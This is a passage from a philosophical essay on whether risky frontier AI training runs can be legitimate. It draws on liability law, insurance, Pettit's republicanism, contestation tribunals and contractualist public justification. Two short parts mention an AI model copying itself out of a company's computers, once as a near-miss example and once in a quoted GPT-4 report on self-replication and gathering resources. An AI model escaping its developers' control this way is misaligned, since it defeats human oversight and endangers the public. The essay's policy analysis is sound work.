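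A company can owe an account to far more people than could sit in the forum that judges it. Courts already act for victims who did not choose the judges. A fairly small forum could act for everyone the training run endangers if it had a duty to consider all of them and they could bring complaints to it. A national regulator answerable only to its own country's voters is unlikely to do this well, because the institutions that make a government responsive to its citizens can work against foreigners. Grant and Keohane add that the world has no working system for suing over cross-border harm.

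### When the harm comes first

Bovens agrees with Grant and Keohane that accountability operates after the fact. This is usually not a serious weakness, because people who expect to answer for their conduct later tend to take more care now. But the forum that judges the actor must survive with its power over the actor intact, and the actor must still have something to lose. Human extinction would rule out both, since it would kill the actor, the members of the forum and anyone who could bring a case.

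The courts might survive a smaller catastrophe, but the company might not have enough money to pay for the damage. Suppose, for illustration, that a company worth $1 trillion starts a training run with a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills a million people, and that courts value each life at $10 million. The accident would do $10 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is 1% of that, or $100 billion. The company can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. The other $90 billion of expected harm falls on other people.

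This affects what a company that cares only about money would do. If the run were expected to make a profit of $50 billion, the shareholders would want to go ahead, even though the expected harm was twice as large. A precaution that cost $20 billion and halved the risk would prevent $50 billion of expected harm. But it would save the company only $5 billion, so the company would not pay for it.

If the possible death toll is eight billion instead of a million, the expected harm rises to $800 trillion, but the company's expected loss stays at $10 billion. The managers would die too, which may deter them more than any fine, but a manager who accepts that risk still hasn't justified it to the other people it endangers.

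The law already tolerates such a gap in nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Victims should get some money quickly, but an accident could do more harm than the capped amount would cover. A supporter of the Act could reply that without a cap there might have been no nuclear industry, and an AI company could make the same argument about its own work. In both cases the public would bear part of the risk so that the industry could exist, and the public should decide whether to accept that.

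### Insurance, near misses and named managers

One way to close the gap is to make the company buy insurance for the full $10 trillion. A competent insurer would charge at least $100 billion, so the company would pay the whole cost of the risk before the run began. It would also have a reason to buy the $20 billion precaution, which should cut the premium by about $50 billion. Kierans and colleagues cite nuclear security research which found that insurers, courts and credit-rating agencies increasingly judge operators on how well they manage risk, not just on whether they meet the minimum rules.

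Insurers can go bankrupt too, so one with $1 trillion to lose could underprice the policy for the same reason that the company underprices the risk. If the law required full cover and nobody could provide it, the run could not go ahead. Some people would welcome that, but the insurance industry would have blocked the run, and it has no more of a mandate from the people at risk than the company does.

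Penalties for near misses avoid the problem that a catastrophe may leave no one to punish. If a model copies itself out of the company's computers and engineers catch it in time, the company and the regulator both still exist, and the company still has money to pay a penalty. This is accountability in the full sense, since a forum can examine what the company did and penalize it.

Fines for near misses might have to be very large. In the example, the company already expects to lose $10 billion, so fines would have to add $90 billion to its expected loss. If the run had a 50% chance of producing a near miss, each fine would have to be $180 billion. At a 10% chance, it would have to be $900 billion, nearly the whole value of the company. Near-miss penalties therefore work best when near misses are common and easy to see. Large fines also give engineers a reason to hide near misses, or not to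 look for them, so the law would have to punish concealment much more severely than the near miss itself.

Heavy penalties can also deter good projects. Grant and Keohane expect the World Bank to avoid building big dams, even where one would help, after the criticism it received for building them. A developer that faced ruin over every incident might hold back a system that would have saved lives.

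Managers have less money than their companies, but they can lose their careers or go to prison, and bankruptcy does not cancel a prison sentence. The main obstacle to personal liability is what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A decision passes through several committees, and some of the people who shaped it leave before anyone finds out it was bad. A forum can punish the organisation, its head, any member it chooses, or each person for their own part. Bovens considers the last option the most morally adequate, but it requires the forum to know who did what. A law could make this easier by requiring a named executive to sign the risk estimate before each run. A prosecutor could then act on a knowingly false estimate without waiting for an accident.

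Whistleblower protection helps the forum get information. An engineer who knows that managers cut a safety test short can tell a regulator, and the company may not fire the engineer for it. Information is only the first part of accountability, because the regulator must also be able to question the company and act on the answers. Whistleblower protection may still matter more in AI than in most industries, since many of the people who understand the risks work for the companies that take them.

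### Account or permission?

Among these measures, only review before the act is designed to stop a first and final disaster, and it is debatable whether review counts as accountability. Grant and Keohane would class it with checks and balances. In their American example, the president's veto is a check, while impeachment is a form of accountability. Bovens also describes accountability as retrospective, but he counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences of being held to account. He adds that ministers may have to justify their position to a parliamentary committee before negotiations in Brussels, and change it if the committee is unconvinced.

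Rost goes further, rating American regulation of AI medical devices as strong on accountability partly because devices are reviewed before they reach the market. *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), a Just Security essay by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, makes the practical argument for acting early that a body which responds only after harm is "structurally too slow for AI".

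Driving licences help to separate the two ideas. A learner who takes a driving test is asking for permission. A driver who appears in court for speeding is giving an account, and if the court takes away the licence, the penalty affects future journeys but the judgment is about a past one. A review of a training run can include both. If the regulator asks why the company ignored a warning in the tests of its last model, and refuses the next run because of the answer, it is holding the company to account. If it asks whether a 1% risk is acceptable, it is deciding whether to give permission, and a company with a perfect record might still be refused. (Whether the people at risk should be able to force such a review is a question about contestability.)

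### Judging the gamble

Irreversibility may seem to matter less because the forum will probably survive. If the risk is 1%, then 99 times out of 100 the run ends safely and a court can still judge the decision to go ahead, just as courts punish drunk drivers who hit no one. In the example with a million lives, a fine of about $91 billion after every safe run would make up the missing $90 billion, and a company worth $1 trillion could pay it.

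This is a good but incomplete answer. The court would have to establish how large the risk had been after an outcome that made the run look harmless, just as the survival of the atmosphere makes the Trinity test look harmless now. A rich company might also come to treat a predictable fine as a price. A fine for a 1% risk of extinction would have to exceed $800 trillion, so the court would have to rely on prison or on breaking up the company. The barons could threaten their king with war only while they were strong enough to fight one, and the court might likewise be too weak to impose either penalty, because a successful run could leave the company much richer and governments dependent on its systems.

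Accountability can largely suffice when the courts would survive the harm and the company or its insurers could pay for it. Negligence law is already more demanding than it may look. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat operator breached its duty of care by not having a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse itself by showing that its rivals were equally careless. Liability for AI is still unsettled, and the European Union abandoned a proposed directive on it in early 2025, but legislators know how to fill gaps of this kind.

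Even when a harm would be irreversible, a forum can hold a company to account for what it does before the catastrophe. It can ask whether the company reported its test results honestly, what it did after a near miss, and whether it kept its promises about its previous model, and it can punish bad answers while there is still time. It cannot hold anyone to account after a run that kills everyone, so somebody with the standing to refuse that run would have to consider it beforehand.

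## Does the power to contest a decision make its risks legitimate?

A regulator might refuse the 1% training run in time, but only if it decided to examine it. Everyone outside the company would then rely on the regulator's diligence as well as the managers' good sense. A power to contest the run would protect them better, because they could bring it before a body able to change or stop it, rather than wait for an official to take an interest. The fullest argument for this power comes from republicanism, a school of political thought that began in ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Its best-known living defender is the philosopher Philip Pettit.

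### The kind master

A slave with a kind master may do whatever he likes without interference, but republicans deny that he is free, since he lives this way only for as long as the master allows it. They call his condition domination. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains that one agent dominates another by having the power to interfere in the other's choices more or less at will. Interfering means removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option, or credibly threatening to do so. For example, an employer who could sack a worker for talking politics may decide to let the worker speak at election time. Pettit considers the worker still unfree in this respect, because the employer decides whether the worker may speak.

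Domination doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it. Someone who learns years later that a neighbour could have ruined them on a whim was unfree at the time without knowing it. Pettit's standard for freedom is that people should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which doesn't require perfect protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that domination comes in degrees, and that people may suffer it even if nobody has total power over them.

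Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, applies the same reasoning to rulers. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act in 1766 after American colonists complained, but it also passed the Declaratory Act, which claimed full power to make laws binding the colonies. This enraged the colonists, because Parliament still had power over them even if it used that power gently. Pettit thinks a virtuous ruler is not much better than a merely kind one. Virtue makes good conduct more reliable, but virtuous people can still give in to temptation or weakness, and power tends to corrupt them. A developer whose managers sincerely want to protect humanity is in a similar position. Their sincerity may lower the risk, which matters a great deal, but everyone else still depends on them staying sincere.

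### When a risk dominates people

In 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets, threw rocks at them and waved guns. One couple, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been run over, complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of the "beta test". The cars never hurt them, but Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue in *Dominating Risk Impositions* that the company wronged such people by making their safety depend on its will. They compare the company to a friend who plays Russian roulette on someone asleep. Even if the gun doesn't fire and the sleeper never finds out, the friend has still had power over whether the sleeper lived.

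On their account, a risk dominates people when it combines power, dependency and arbitrariness. The person imposing the risk has power over those who bear it, and they are dependent if they cannot escape without unreasonable sacrifice. The power is arbitrary if its holder can use it at will, without having to justify it or face a significant penalty. In Chandler, the companies did not have to consult the residents. Some had moved their tests to Arizona from states such as California to avoid stricter safety rules.

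The training run has all of these features if no law prevents it. The managers can endanger everyone, nobody can escape the danger, and the run starts when the managers decide. They would face no penalty if the run went well, and their own deaths in an accident would be bad luck rather than a penalty for taking the gamble.

Under Pettit's definition, the power to interfere is enough for domination, so a company that could start the run at will dominates everyone even if its managers have decided against it. This sounds harsh on cautious managers, but it is a good reason to put every company that could start such a run under the law, including those that promise not to.

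The obvious objection is that the account condemns ordinary activities. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park puts strangers at slight risk without asking them, and drivers do the same every day. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination counts against an act but is not decisive, and that the benefits of driving or playing frisbee may outweigh it. This reply is risky for them because a developer can likewise say that new medicines outweigh the domination in the training run. They say that a resident of Chandler might one day benefit from self-driving cars and still have a complaint, but they do not explain how large a benefit must be to outweigh domination.

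A better reply is that drivers have much less arbitrary power, because they need licences and must obey speed limits. The frisbee player's neighbours can object or move to another bench. The training run has no such checks unless somebody builds them.

Small children need separate treatment because Pettit's theory concerns relations between adults, and even the best parents decide what risks their children face. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that endangering a child may be wrong for a different reason, such as a failure of care. So children's claim to protection doesn't depend on whether they can contest the run themselves.

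### Control in place of consent

Pettit gives an example of interference without domination. Suppose a man spends too much on impulsive weekends abroad, so he hands his passport to a friend and tells her to return it only at a week's notice. One Friday he begs for it and she refuses. She has stopped him from travelling, but on terms he set, so she has not imposed her will on him.

A state cannot get terms like these from each citizen, because citizens disagree and the terms must be the same for all. Pettit proposes that citizens instead share equally in controlling the state. The state can then tax and coerce people who never consented to it, and pass laws that some of them hate, without dominating anyone. He argues separately that people are not dominated merely by being born into a world of states. He also prefers shared control to majority rule, because a minority that must accept whatever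 the majority wants lives under someone else's will.

Control, in this sense, means influencing something in a particular direction. A man who wanders onto a motorway influences the traffic because cars brake and swerve around him, but a police officer who waves the cars into another lane controls it because they go where she intends. Protesters who block a laboratory's gates for an hour influence its work, but they have no control over a training run unless their objections can change it in the direction they support. Since people object for conflicting reasons, Pettit looks for a direction in considerations that everyone accepts as relevant, such as safety and fairness, even if people weigh them differently.

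He requires that people share this control equally, that it not depend on the ruler's goodwill, and that it be effective. Each of these conditions would be hard to meet for the training run.

Equal sharing of control means that no group's wishes count for more than another's. Currently, managers and large shareholders would have most of the control over the run. Citizens of the country where it takes place would have some, through elections, and foreigners would have almost none. Foreigners are in much the same position as the American colonists. If another country's legislature bans the run, it is doing them a favor, which it can withdraw the next year without asking them.

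Pettit is more hopeful about international institutions. In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002), he argues that national governments can insist that such institutions explain themselves and hear complaints, and can take up complaints for their own citizens. Campaign groups can do so too. But he makes an exception for institutions dominated by one country or a small group of them. That exception is large in AI, because few countries have companies able to train the most capable models.

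The goodwill condition is the hardest one to meet for companies that consult the public voluntarily. Pettit imagines a committee that governs a country and always decides on grounds that everyone accepts as relevant. Its subjects can hardly complain about its reasoning, but it still dominates them because nothing forces it to reason that way. A company that publishes its plans, invites criticism and takes most of the advice is in the same position as the committee. Its critics may improve the run and even save lives, but they have influence only as long as the managers want to listen.

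*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) describes several attempts by AI companies to involve the public. Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, Meta tried out citizens' assemblies, and OpenAI paid for research on democratic ways of governing AI. In such exercises, the company generally keeps the right to choose the questions and to judge whether the answers are feasible. It could give up that right by signing an agreement that outside critics can enforce in court and managers cannot cancel. The critics' influence would then no longer depend on the company's goodwill, but a company that picked its own critics would still not share control equally.

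Pettit makes a similar point in a dispute with the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the deeper wrong is being made another person's inferior. Kolodny lists conditions under which officials do not make citizens their inferiors, such as giving everyone equal influence and answering to the public. Pettit asks whether a constitution forces officials to meet these conditions or whether they merely choose to. Only the first would protect citizens from domination. The same question applies to a developer's safety policy, since a rule that the board can rewrite just before the run restrains the company only if the board lets it.

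The last condition is that control should work in practice. A tribunal with strong powers does little if it takes two years to hear a challenge to a three-month training run, or if the company can move the run to a country with no tribunal, much as the self-driving cars were moved to Arizona.

### Tough luck

No system removes all discretion from those in power, so Pettit needs a way to tell when control over them is effective enough. His test is whether people who dislike a decision have good reason to regard it as tough luck. Suppose the government plans to build a prison behind a woman's house. She can treat the decision somewhat like a natural accident if it came from a system that she and everyone else could influence equally, and that would have picked the same site whatever officials thought of her. She can't treat it that way if the minister chose the site because her street votes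 for the opposition.

The test concerns what people have reason to think, so a system can pass even if some losers wrongly believe that officials were hostile to them, or if an official was hostile but didn't affect the result. The test also rules out indifference, so a system that ignored the woman's street because nobody important lived there would fail.

If astronomers found an asteroid with a 1% chance of destroying the Earth, and nobody could deflect it, that would be tough luck for everyone. The training run carries the same risk, but people have good reason to resent it if a few managers could have called it off and did not have to consider anyone else. Now suppose a public body approves the run after reviewing all the evidence and hearing objections from all over the world. It gives reasons that its critics accept as relevant, and it would have refused if the tests had gone worse.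 A woman who argued against the run and lost could reasonably call that tough luck. On Pettit's theory, nobody would be dominating her, even though she would bear a risk of death that she had refused to accept.

The prison example may make this conclusion look easier to accept than it is. The woman near the prison can keep campaigning to have it closed, and Pettit says that passing the test need not end such campaigns. After a fatal training run nobody could campaign, so all the control has to come before the run starts.

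### Authors and editors

Elections give the public one kind of control. Pettit compares voters to an author, because they choose the representatives who propose laws and policies. But an elected government may serve only the majority, or let wealthy insiders slip their own interests into its decisions. The public therefore also needs to act as an editor, who challenges what should not be in the text. People do this through courts, tribunals, ombudsmen, the media and street protests. Pettit includes civil disobedience, in which people openly break a law and accept the punishment to show that the law should change.

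A good editor influences much more than the sentences she cuts. Writers who expect her to object will leave bad sentences out, and she shares responsibility for the passages she lets stand. Similarly, a developer that expected a hard hearing might add safeguards before anyone complained. An editor can also issue guidelines in advance, as a legislature does when it bans certain kinds of training run.

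However, Pettit pairs contestation with elections because each guards against a different mistake. Elections help the public find policies worth having, and contestation helps it get rid of policies that serve only a faction. If a company set up an excellent appeals system for its own training runs, the public could revise a plan it had never asked for. The power to contest a run would make it less arbitrary, but on Pettit's theory the run would be fully legitimate only if those at risk also had a share in deciding what kinds of run to allow.

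### What working contestation needs

Abiri thinks people who live under AI systems need a credible second look at decisions, with challenges that are easy to bring, an impartial reviewer and an effective remedy. He also wants published timetables, and remedies that correct a bad rule as well as the bad result. His main concern is whether people will accept AI systems that rank posts or sift job applications. A rejected applicant can get a second look after the rejection, but the people at risk from a training run need one between the company's decision to go ahead and the start of the run.

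The company must therefore give notice while it can still change the plan. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews with AI practitioners that suggest commercial laboratories tend to consult the public quickly and on narrow questions, and seldom when deciding what to build. Consultation often covers a single component, such as the user interface. A useful notice would describe the purpose of the run, the estimated risk, the planned safeguards and the safer alternatives the company had rejected. It would have to appear months before the start date, in a form that foreign governments and campaign groups could use.

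Challengers also need standing, the right to bring a case. If a court heard only people who could show a special injury, it would turn everyone away, because the run endangers everyone alike. The right need not belong to every individual. Cohen and Suzor stress that people must be able to organise, because groups can pool money and expertise that individuals lack. A tribunal could hear recognised groups and governments, including foreign ones, and combine similar complaints into one case.

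Challengers need access to the evidence. If only the company has the test results, its critics can do little more than say they are worried. Some evidence may be too dangerous to publish, since a description of how a model helps make a weapon might help someone make one. Independent experts could examine such material in private and report what it shows about the risk. Cohen and Suzor list access to independent information among their requirements for public contestation, along with the capacity to organise and a separation of powers.

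The company must then answer the challenge and give reasons. If it has to explain on the record why it thinks the risk is 1%, the tribunal can check each step of its reasoning and compare the answer with what the company told its investors.

Finally, a body must have the power to suspend the run. If the run continues while the tribunal deliberates, the challengers may win their case too late. The company should not choose this body's members, control their pay or be able to dismiss them. A suspension could last until the tribunal decides, with a deadline so that it does not become permanent by neglect.

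Pettit adds two conditions that no forum can create for itself. The parties must broadly agree on which considerations are relevant, and people on all sides must trust the forum to be impartial. Such agreement and trust may be scarce in a dispute between people who think advanced AI could kill everyone and people who think that fear is absurd. Even so, the two sides can agree that a large chance of killing everyone would be a reason to stop, and then argue about how large the chance is.

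### Voting on data centers

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local measures to restrict data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI. A company can ignore a focus group, but it cannot lawfully build where a binding vote forbids it. In this respect the voters had more power than anyone in the consultations that Cohen and Suzor describe. But the votes mostly concerned land, electricity bills, water and air pollution, and had little to do with catastrophe. They gave voters control over a building site but hardly any over training runs, because a company could build in another town. That would relieve the neighbours of noise and higher bills but leave them at the same risk from a training run.

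Pettit has a more general worry about government by referendum. Suppose three residents, who are each perfectly consistent, vote on three connected questions.

| | Do we want the new AI services? | Do they require a data center here? | Should we allow one here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Cara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The town has voted for the services, agreed that they require a local data center, and refused to have one. Nobody can ask the town to explain itself, because no single mind made the decision. Pettit concludes that referendums should be occasional and that representatives, who can notice a contradiction and fix it, should make most decisions. Such contradictions are less of a problem for a single vote on a single site than they would be if voters had to settle the many connected questions about which training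 runs to permit and under what safeguards.

### Lobbies, delays and unelected judges

The power to contest a decision favours people who are already organised. Pettit admits that lobbies can unbalance public consultations, and few groups are better placed to lobby than AI companies, with their money and technical staff. Residents can outvote these companies on a local data center, but they do so to protect their own water and utility bills. A challenge to a training run would protect everyone, including people who did not help to bring it, so each person would have a reason to let others pay for it.

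Public money for challengers would help if the company had no say in who received it. Pettit himself suggests the deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers pick a random sample of people, let them question experts and discuss the issue, and then record their opinions. The people sampled don't need to be organised, so lobbies lose much of their advantage. But somebody must choose the experts and write the briefing papers, and a poll can't stop anything unless the law gives its result some force.

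Another objection is that the power to contest becomes a veto. Challengers have to persuade a tribunal, so one person's refusal can't stop a training run, but repeated challenges might delay it until the company gave up. If the run would have led to new medicines, the delay would harm people who needed them. Deadlines would limit the problem, as would a rule against reopening an approved run without new evidence. Some bias towards stopping would remain, because a tribunal can forbid a run but cannot order one. Under Pettit's scheme, people who want the benefits would have to press for them through elections.

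Kolodny and Thomas Simpson object that any public strong enough to check the state could itself dominate individuals. Pettit answers that the public, as he imagines it, has no general power to make plans and carry them out. It acts only through arrangements laid down in advance, such as elections and rights of appeal, so it cannot decide to target someone. This answer works less well for the members of a tribunal, who can meet and form plans. They would need their own limits, which might include hearing only cases that others bring, on grounds set by law, and having to publish their reasons.

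The hardest objection is that such a tribunal could overrule a majority. Pettit defends unelected bodies where politicians would be strongly tempted to decide badly. An independent central bank sets interest rates because voters would press an elected government to think too short-term, and an electoral commission draws constituency boundaries because politicians would draw them to their own advantage. A government that hoped for economic growth or military advantage from the training run might be similarly tempted to approve it without proper scrutiny.

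Roussin (2013), in *Démocratie contestataire ou contestation de la démocratie*, doubts that bodies of this kind improve democracy. They take decisions away from citizens and their representatives, or correct those decisions afterwards, in the name of better results. She objects that experts have taken over much of the institutional work of contestation, and argues that they may be contesting democracy itself unless democratic control over them becomes tighter. She does not object to protest or press investigations, and notes that early democrats tried to create popular bodies to watch over their representatives, such as Pennsylvania's council of censors.

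Her criticism has force against a tribunal that chose for itself how much risk humanity should bear. It has less force if an elected legislature set the limit, and could change it after open debate, while the tribunal decided only whether the company's evidence showed that the run's risk was below that limit.

The objection also holds only if the majority speaks for the people at risk. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote for the run would leave out the other 96%. A tribunal that overruled the Americans and stopped the run might protect everyone else, but it would have no mandate from them either. Pettit mentions a proposal for a second assembly of the United Nations, elected by the world's people, which could challenge what governments do at the UN. If such an assembly could appoint the tribunal and set its limit, people outside the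 United States would have some control over the run, and those who lost the argument would have a better reason to call their loss tough luck.

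## What reasons would developers owe to the people they put at risk?

Suppose a woman argues against the 1% training run before a tribunal and loses. She will want to know why the tribunal let a company risk her life, and hearing that it had the power to decide will not satisfy her. She can fairly ask for a reason she could accept, even if she has no use for the company's products. If the company had started the run without going to any tribunal, it would owe her an explanation all the more.

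People who ask AI companies to be more open may want information, reasons or public justification. Information includes the results of a company's safety tests. Reasons explain why, given those results, the company thinks the training run is worth the danger. A public justification gives reasons that reasonable people with differing outlooks could accept. "We wanted to beat our rivals" is a reason, and perhaps an honest one, but it gives the people put at risk no grounds for accepting that risk.

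As Häggström recounts, OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that describing the risks fully would take more research. Readers learned something about the danger from this, but not why releasing the model was worth whatever danger remained.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, a law is publicly justified if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it, even if nobody has presented those reasons. That makes sense for a smoking ban, because anyone can work out the reasons for it. But the reasons for a training run are mostly test results and judgments inside the company. Outsiders cannot tell whether they have sufficient reason to accept the run until they hear those reasons.

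### Reasons that citizens share

Rawls built public justification into his test of legitimate government. Under his liberal principle of legitimacy, political power is legitimate only when its holders exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational people, can endorse. He assumed that free people will always disagree about religion and the good life, even when they are neither foolish nor selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* lists the causes he gave for this disagreement, which he called the burdens of judgment. For example, evidence is complex and points in different directions, and people's experience of life affects how they weigh it. Reasonable people accept that these burdens affect everyone, so when they argue about basic political questions, they rely on values such as freedom and equality and on undisputed facts.

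Rawls applied this restriction to constitutional essentials and basic justice, not to ordinary legislation. A law that lets a company risk everyone's life would surely count as a matter of basic justice. But his principle is about political power, so it applies more clearly to the legislature that permits the run than to the company. Most theorists in this tradition also take the public to be the members of one nation-state and tend to leave out future generations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An American legislature could therefore satisfy their version of the principle without considering what a farmer in Kenya could accept.

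Many public reason theorists presume in favour of liberty, so anyone who wants to coerce other people has to justify it. This presumption cannot decide between a training run and a ban on it, because both need justifying. A developer could argue that if some reasonable people could reject the ban, the ban is unjustified and the company may go ahead. But the philosopher Stanley Benn put the burden of justification "on the interferer", and a company that might kill its neighbours interferes with them at least as much as a legislature that tells it to stop.

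### One reason for everyone, or a different reason for each

Most followers of Rawls think a law must be justified to everyone by the same reasons, or at least the same kind of reasons. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier think this requirement is too demanding. Vallier's *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason* (2010) defends the alternative, called convergence, in which people may support a law for reasons they do not share. Similarly, a person with apples who wants bananas and a person with bananas who wants apples each have a good reason to trade, and neither needs to care about the other's reason. Two believers of different faiths might likewise support the same law, each on the basis of their own scripture.

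Convergence looks attractive to a company that can offer everyone something, because the company wouldn't need a single argument that convinced them all. It could promise medicines to the sick, returns to investors and better weapons to generals. But convergence theorists also let people object for private reasons. Someone whose religion forbids making artificial minds has a reason to reject a training run that others can understand, even if they think the religion is false. A strict Rawlsian could set that objection aside as sectarian more easily than Gaus and Vallier could.

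Gaus expects many rules to survive such objections because people compare them with having no rules at all. Almost any traffic code, for example, is better than none. The alternative to the training run is much milder, because life would go on as it did the day before. Developers would have to satisfy eight billion people and could not exempt those who object, so convergence probably makes the run harder to justify.

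Jonathan Quong, who defends shared reasons, doubts that people who support the same policy for different reasons can regard one another as justified in supporting it. His doubt has some force here, because a patient who hopes for a cure would have to believe that an investor's wish for a higher return justifies the investor in supporting a gamble with the patient's life.

### What nobody could reasonably reject

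The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a test that fits companies better, because it requires acts of any kind to be justifiable to people everywhere. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles for general conduct that "no one could reasonably reject". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that each person's objection to a principle is compared with the objections other people would have to the alternatives. If every alternative would burden someone else more heavily, a reasonable person withdraws the objection.

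Under contractualism, people may object only on their own behalf, so small complaints never add up to outweigh a large one. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. Contractualists would save Ann no matter how many people would get headaches.

Risk complicates this. Suppose Bob benefits from cars all his life, until a careful driver accidentally kills him. In hindsight, he would have been better off without cars, and nobody else would have lost as much from a ban as he lost from the accident. If his objection counts, nobody may drive. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the dilemma. If contractualists judge a risk by the harm that results, they can hardly justify most public policy. If they judge it by each person's prospects beforehand, they seem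 to end up doing ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, judges a risky choice by each person's prospects beforehand, rather than by the outcomes. In his main example, as Rüger describes it, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die. Someone who looks only at the worst result for any child must choose the first vaccine. Frick chooses the second because it gives every child better prospects. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child on average.

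Doctors who chose the vaccine that gave each child the best prospects could tell every family, including those whose child died, that they had done what was best for that child. They could not say this if they used a vaccine that was certain to fail 1,000 children whose names they knew. Scanlon at first judged risks by their results, but he later changed his position and credited Frick's argument.

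### The patient and the child

The training run's risks and benefits fall unevenly, unlike the vaccine's. Suppose a patient has one year to live and a medicine from the run would add ten more, while a healthy child has 80 years ahead. Suppose also that the company could remove the danger by waiting five years. That would be too late for the patient, but the child would lose nothing by the delay.

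| Years of life left | Dying patient | Healthy child |
|---|---|---|
| The company waits | 1 | 80 |
| It runs now and all goes well | 11 | 80 |
| It runs now and everyone dies | 0 | 0 |
| Average if it runs now | 10.89 | 79.2 |
| Gain or loss from running now | +9.89 | −0.8 |

In expectation, the patient would lose almost ten years if the company waits, while the child would lose less than ten months if it runs now. Frick's view favours whoever has the strongest individual claim, so the company should go ahead, even if there were only one such patient and two billion such children, because the children's losses may not be added together. If we instead compare the worst result for each person, the company should wait, because an accident would take 80 years from the child and waiting would take only ten from the patient.

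Both verdicts are hard to believe. The first, that the patient's claim outweighs the children's, has a problem that contractualists know from a case about a minefield. A hundred workers are in a field with one hidden mine, which is certain to injure one of them badly. A bystander could disarm it but would catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. If each worker's claim is discounted to reflect a 1% chance of injury, it is only a tenth as strong as the bystander's, so the bystander may leave the mine alone. Most people think the bystander should disarm it.

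Judging by results has a problem peculiar to risks like the training run, in which either everyone dies or nobody does. With the second vaccine, some child is almost certain to die, but 99 times out of 100 the training run would leave no victim to complain. If a complaint counts only when somebody is nearly sure to have it, nobody has a complaint against the run, but if any possible victim counts, however unlikely, even crossing the street would be impermissible.

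A better answer is to apply Scanlon's test to principles, as he intended, and not to one run on its own. A principle that allowed this run would allow the next company to do the same for its own patients. After 14 such runs in quick succession the child would have lost about ten and a half years on average, more than the patient gained from the first. The child's parents could then reasonably reject the principle on prospects alone. (If the only alternative were never to build the system, the child might want one run too, since medicines that added ten months to an 80-year life would make up for the risk.)

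Some people want none of the benefits. The encyclopedia gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who avoids modern technology and is killed by debris falling from an aeroplane. Contractualists can reply that Jeb gains from living in a society where people, including him, are free to follow their own values, and that this freedom involves small risks to others. This reply works fairly well for aeroplanes, but Jeb can still live by his own values in a society that forbids private companies from imposing a 1% risk of death on everyone.

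### Which reasons could pass

Medical benefit is the best reason a developer might give, because nearly everyone wants to live longer and with less pain, whatever their religion or politics. But whether it justifies a training run depends on the alternatives. If a narrower system for designing drugs could deliver most of the same medicines at much lower risk, the developer could not use the medicines to justify building the more dangerous system.

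National advantage gives only some of the people at risk a reason to accept it. An American might accept a little danger in return for a stronger America, but a Brazilian would face the same danger and end up in a weaker position. A government could instead argue that the training run would protect everyone from a more reckless developer, which foreigners might accept. It would then need evidence that the rival is more reckless and that the run would stop it.

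Shareholders' interest in profit counts for something, but it is a weak reason to risk other people's lives, because another billion dollars makes little difference to someone who is already rich. The company could try to strengthen its case by sharing the money with the people it puts at risk. But if a life is valued at $10 million, a 1% risk of death would be worth about $100,000 to each person, and no company could pay that to everyone. Promising to compensate victims afterwards would cost less, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that compensating victims is part of what makes everyday risks acceptable, and that contractualists who judge a risk only by people's prospects beforehand cannot explain why victims are owed compensation.

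Some supporters of AI appeal to the value of a future in which far more people live far better lives. Scanlon's test excludes this reason because it concerns how good the world would be, not what any particular person stands to lose. Rawls's followers would probably exclude it too, since reasonable people disagree about whether merely possible people matter. The argument can also be turned against developers. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10<sup>16</sup> people could yet live on Earth. A 1% chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 100 trillion lives, and anyone who took that figure seriously would want the company to wait.

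A more modest version does better. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that other dangers might destroy humanity anyway, and that AI might save us from them. People alive now could accept that reason on their own behalf.

A developer's private confidence in its safety work is not a reason for anyone else, even if it is well founded and the engineers are entitled to hold it. Gaus counts a reason as openly justified only if it would survive sustained criticism and new information, and confidence that has never been shared outside the company has faced neither. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years and resigned over its leadership and decision-making, ranks the kinds of evidence that a system is safe in his *Principles for the AGI Race*. He puts mathematical proof at the top and "vibes" at the bottom, just below an argument that no outsider has examined.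 He thinks people who have spent years building something and trying to make it safe cannot be relied on to think critically about how it might fail.

### Arguing about the odds

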